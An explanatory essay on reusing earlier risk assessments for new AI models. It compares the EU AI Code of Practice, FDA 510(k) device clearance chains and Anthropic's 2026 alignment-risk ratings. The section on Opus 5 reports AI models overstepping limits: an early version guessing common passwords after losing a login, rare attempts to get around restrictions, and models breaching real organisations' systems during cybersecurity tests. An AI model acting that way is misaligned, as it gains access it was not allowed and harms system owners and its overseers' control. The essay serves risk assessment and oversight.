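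If each new model is compared only with the one before it, risk can build up gradually. When each model is 5% riskier than its predecessor, an increase a signatory might call immaterial, the tenth successor is 63% riskier than the original (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Comparing every model with the original, or doing a full assessment every few models, would reveal the increase.

No provider appears to have announced using the provision. Its use would be hard to detect, because the provider sends its justification to the AI Office and does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, plus xAI for the safety chapter only, and did not mention any revision of the July 2025 text.

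### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer record with this kind of rule. Most medical devices that need its review before sale go through the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Most applications include no clinical trial.

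Like the EU's Code, the law accepted older products as references. A device on sale before 28 May 1976 could be a predicate even if the FDA had never assessed it. The law also clearly allows chains, in which a predicate was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier device. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain behind DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, through 95 earlier devices over about five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical study, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

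Each step in such a chain may look reasonable. One predicate supports the shape of the cup and another the choice of metal, but the rules don't require a predicate that shows the two work together. An AI company could make the same mistake by taking the evidence for a model from one deployment, for its tools from a second and for its human review from a third. The reviewer might miss a much larger share of the errors made with the new tools than of those in the third deployment.

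Two studies in *JAMA* in 2023 examined whether problems pass from predicates to later devices. Everhart and colleagues studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 4,007 (11.4%) had a recall in one of the two more serious classes. Devices whose predicates had recalls were more likely to be recalled themselves.

Kadakia and colleagues studied Class I recalls, the most serious kind, in which a device could reasonably be expected to cause serious injury or death. They identified predicates for 127 devices with Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021, and 56 of those devices (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. A device with such a predicate was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall itself (95% range 3.6 to 11.4).

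That is a large relative risk, but it doesn't show that the new devices inherited their predicates' defects. Some kinds of device, such as those that keep a patient alive, are more likely to need a serious recall in any generation. The absolute risk may also be small. If 0.2% of devices without a recalled predicate had a Class I recall (an invented figure), the rate for devices with a recalled predicate would be about 1.3%.

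A predicate's recall is useful whichever explanation is right, because a reviewer can look it up before clearing the new device. In 2023 the FDA proposed guidance encouraging makers to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. A recall doesn't automatically cancel the clearance of devices that already relied on the predicate. The EU's six-month rule is stricter here because it requires the company to go back to the later model.

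Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, in the *Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, found that more than a third of the AI-based medical devices they studied traced their approval back to a device without AI. For example, the older device might be ordinary image-viewing software, and the new one a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Both display scans, but the viewing software doesn't look for tumours, so its record can't be used to estimate how often the new program will miss one.

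Lee, Patel and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, about 6%, had been recalled, in 182 recall events. About 43% of these events came within a year of clearance. The 6% isn't comparable with Everhart's 11.4%, because many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a short time. The early recalls suggest that some problems appeared as soon as the devices were used on ordinary patients in ordinary hospitals. Lee and colleagues did not test whether a recalled predicate raised a device's risk of recall.

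### The case for equivalence

The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route. Defenders of the route argue that most are modest changes to familiar products, and that a new clinical trial for each would delay improvements without finding much. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calculated that more than 99% of the applications he examined had not led to a Class I recall.

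In 2011, however, a US Institute of Medicine panel concluded that clearance does not establish that a device is safe and effective, because many of the original predicates were never found to be so. The panel recommended replacing the route, but the FDA declined. Low recall rates don't fully answer the panel's objection, since a recall requires someone to notice the problem, and recall counts don't account for how often doctors use each device.

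Equivalence works well for a small change to a product with a long, well-monitored record. It is much weaker when the predicate's record is short or unknown, as it is for most AI deployments, which also change faster than hip implants.

The FDA lets the maker of an AI device submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes that stay within it don't need a new application. A company with two support agents could do the same internally. It might decide in advance that a new model may replace the old one if the new model follows no more than 2% of harmful instructions on a fixed test, and that any new write permission requires a fresh assessment.

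### What triggers a new assessment

Each time AI developers change a model, they face the question of whether the earlier assessment still applies. Samwald and colleagues require a signatory to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Their examples include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, a new kind of use, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

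The most useful of these triggers is one the company writes itself. The company's report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold, and the company should update the report when one occurs. For support agent A, the list might include the removal of the human reviewer or a rise in harmful instructions above 200 a year. Another team wanting to apply A's result to agent B could check B against this list in an afternoon.

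Developers' policies have used both fixed and flexible triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective computing power of the last model to undergo one, or after six months of further improvements. Measuring from the last assessed model ensured that a series of smaller increases would eventually trigger an assessment. If each new model had three times the computing power of the one before, the second would have nine times that of the assessed model and would need an assessment. Under a rule that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, these increases would never trigger one.

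OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more flexible. It covered new frontier models, as well as significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model that meant the earlier report no longer reasonably applied. This rule is closer to what a PRA needs, because the same model can become much riskier with new permissions. But it also leaves more to the judgement of a company that wants to launch.

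Anthropic now assesses individual models separately from its models as a group. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company evaluates each new model and describes how the results change its latest Risk Report, which covers all its models and comes out on a separate schedule. For models that don't push the frontier of capability, Anthropic may omit expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It reasons that such work is unlikely to change the result.

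The word "frontier" can change which models a commitment covers. Anthropic had promised certain reports for future models more capable than Opus 4.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 first described this as covering "all future models" above that level. Four days after its first correction notice, Anthropic changed the phrase to "all future frontier models", explaining that this matched the original commitment. The earlier wording would also have covered a model more capable than Opus 4.5 but less capable than Anthropic's best.

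### How Opus 5 earned "very low"

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and rated its alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that a model's own misaligned actions will substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic based the rating on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". Opus 5 was not more capable overall, its alignment appeared no more worrying, and its ability to act covertly gave Anthropic no reason to be less confident than before.

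Fable 5's rating updated an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the argument for Opus 5 had at least two links. Each link included new evidence, which a bare claim of equivalence would not. Anthropic monitored the training of Opus 5, tested its ability to sabotage work without detection and reviewed its behavior inside the company. The model tried to get around a restriction or gain access it shouldn't have had in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That rate was comparable to the rate for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions. An early version of Opus 5 that had lost its login to a service tried to guess common passwords.

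The comparison of capabilities was less tidy.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images (score) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Complete software exploits (number) | 2 | 132 | 99 |
| Anthropic's overall capability index | – | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| Speeding up AI training, hard version | – | 8.4× | 14.2× |
| Writing a compiler (tests passed) | – | 85.3% | 80.9% |

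Opus 5 was clearly worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software. The two were statistically indistinguishable on the overall index, and Opus 5 scored slightly higher in virology. If Anthropic had tried to use Mythos 5 as a reference under the EU's provision, it would have had to argue that Opus 5's higher virology score was negligible or harmless.

For biological weapons, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5. It held no sessions with expert testers and ran no uplift trials, because it judged that the model did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos 5. This reasoning is slightly circular. The two models scored about the same on the automated tests, so the claim that Opus 5 was weaker had to rest on other evidence, and a trial with human participants could have provided some.

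Anthropic asked each model to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one attempt. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs can't establish much, because even if both models completed such a project one time in three, Mythos 5 would succeed once and Opus 5 would fail twice about 15% of the time (1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Anthropic had seen the same endless checking in other tasks, which makes its conclusion more plausible than the three runs alone would.

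In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi agreed that it made sense to judge the model against Mythos 5, provided that Anthropic had confirmed that its lower price and higher speed didn't change the answer. This condition is important because Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, and a cheaper model will probably get more use. He also objected that Opus 5 had reached the top of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic had to rely on impressions. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its automated research tasks no longer show whether a model is below its risk threshold. It relied most on its staff's experience of working with Opus 5.

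### Why the rating changed to "low"

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) raised the rated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated alignment test. It was also much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it had been given, and outside evaluators including METR tested it before release.

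Anthropic had already lowered its confidence in August, so the new model did not cause the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says the company had become more uncertain after the disclosures that models had breached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed the first of these breaches six days after it released Opus 5. The breaches involved older models, so the rating of Opus 5 became doubtful without any new finding about Opus 5 itself.

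| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Low |

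Opus 5.5's higher risk label doesn't show that it is riskier than Opus 5, because the two ratings use different evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts put the yearly risk from Opus 5 at 1 in 10,000 in July, and the disclosures then led them to multiply their estimates for all models by ten, raising Opus 5 to 1 in 1,000. If they put Opus 5.5 at 1 in 2,000, that would be five times the July estimate for Opus 5 but half the updated one. To compare the two models fairly, Anthropic would have to rate both again using what it knows now.

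The same label can also cover different levels of risk. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February. In July it used "very low" again for Opus 5, but stated that the risk was higher than for models before Mythos Preview, such as Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 has a similar qualification. A label can even be published in error. Anthropic (2026) at first described the risk from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "low" in its summary, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed section. Anyone who reuses a rating should therefore include its reasoning and date.

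Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes this easier by dividing its argument into numbered claims. Four kinds of evidence support the claim that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and the results of their alignment tests. An assessment of a later model can reuse the first two with little extra work. The third needs checking whenever the training changes, and the fourth requires new tests for every model.

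The same report has updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so a statement that a model "does not cross the threshold" may mean something different before and after August. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic rechecked the specific weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the biological threshold and found that several had not improved. This uses the earlier assessment better than comparing total scores would, because it checks whether the original reasons still hold. If the next model no longer has those weaknesses, Anthropic will need a new argument even if the model's benchmark scores have barely changed.
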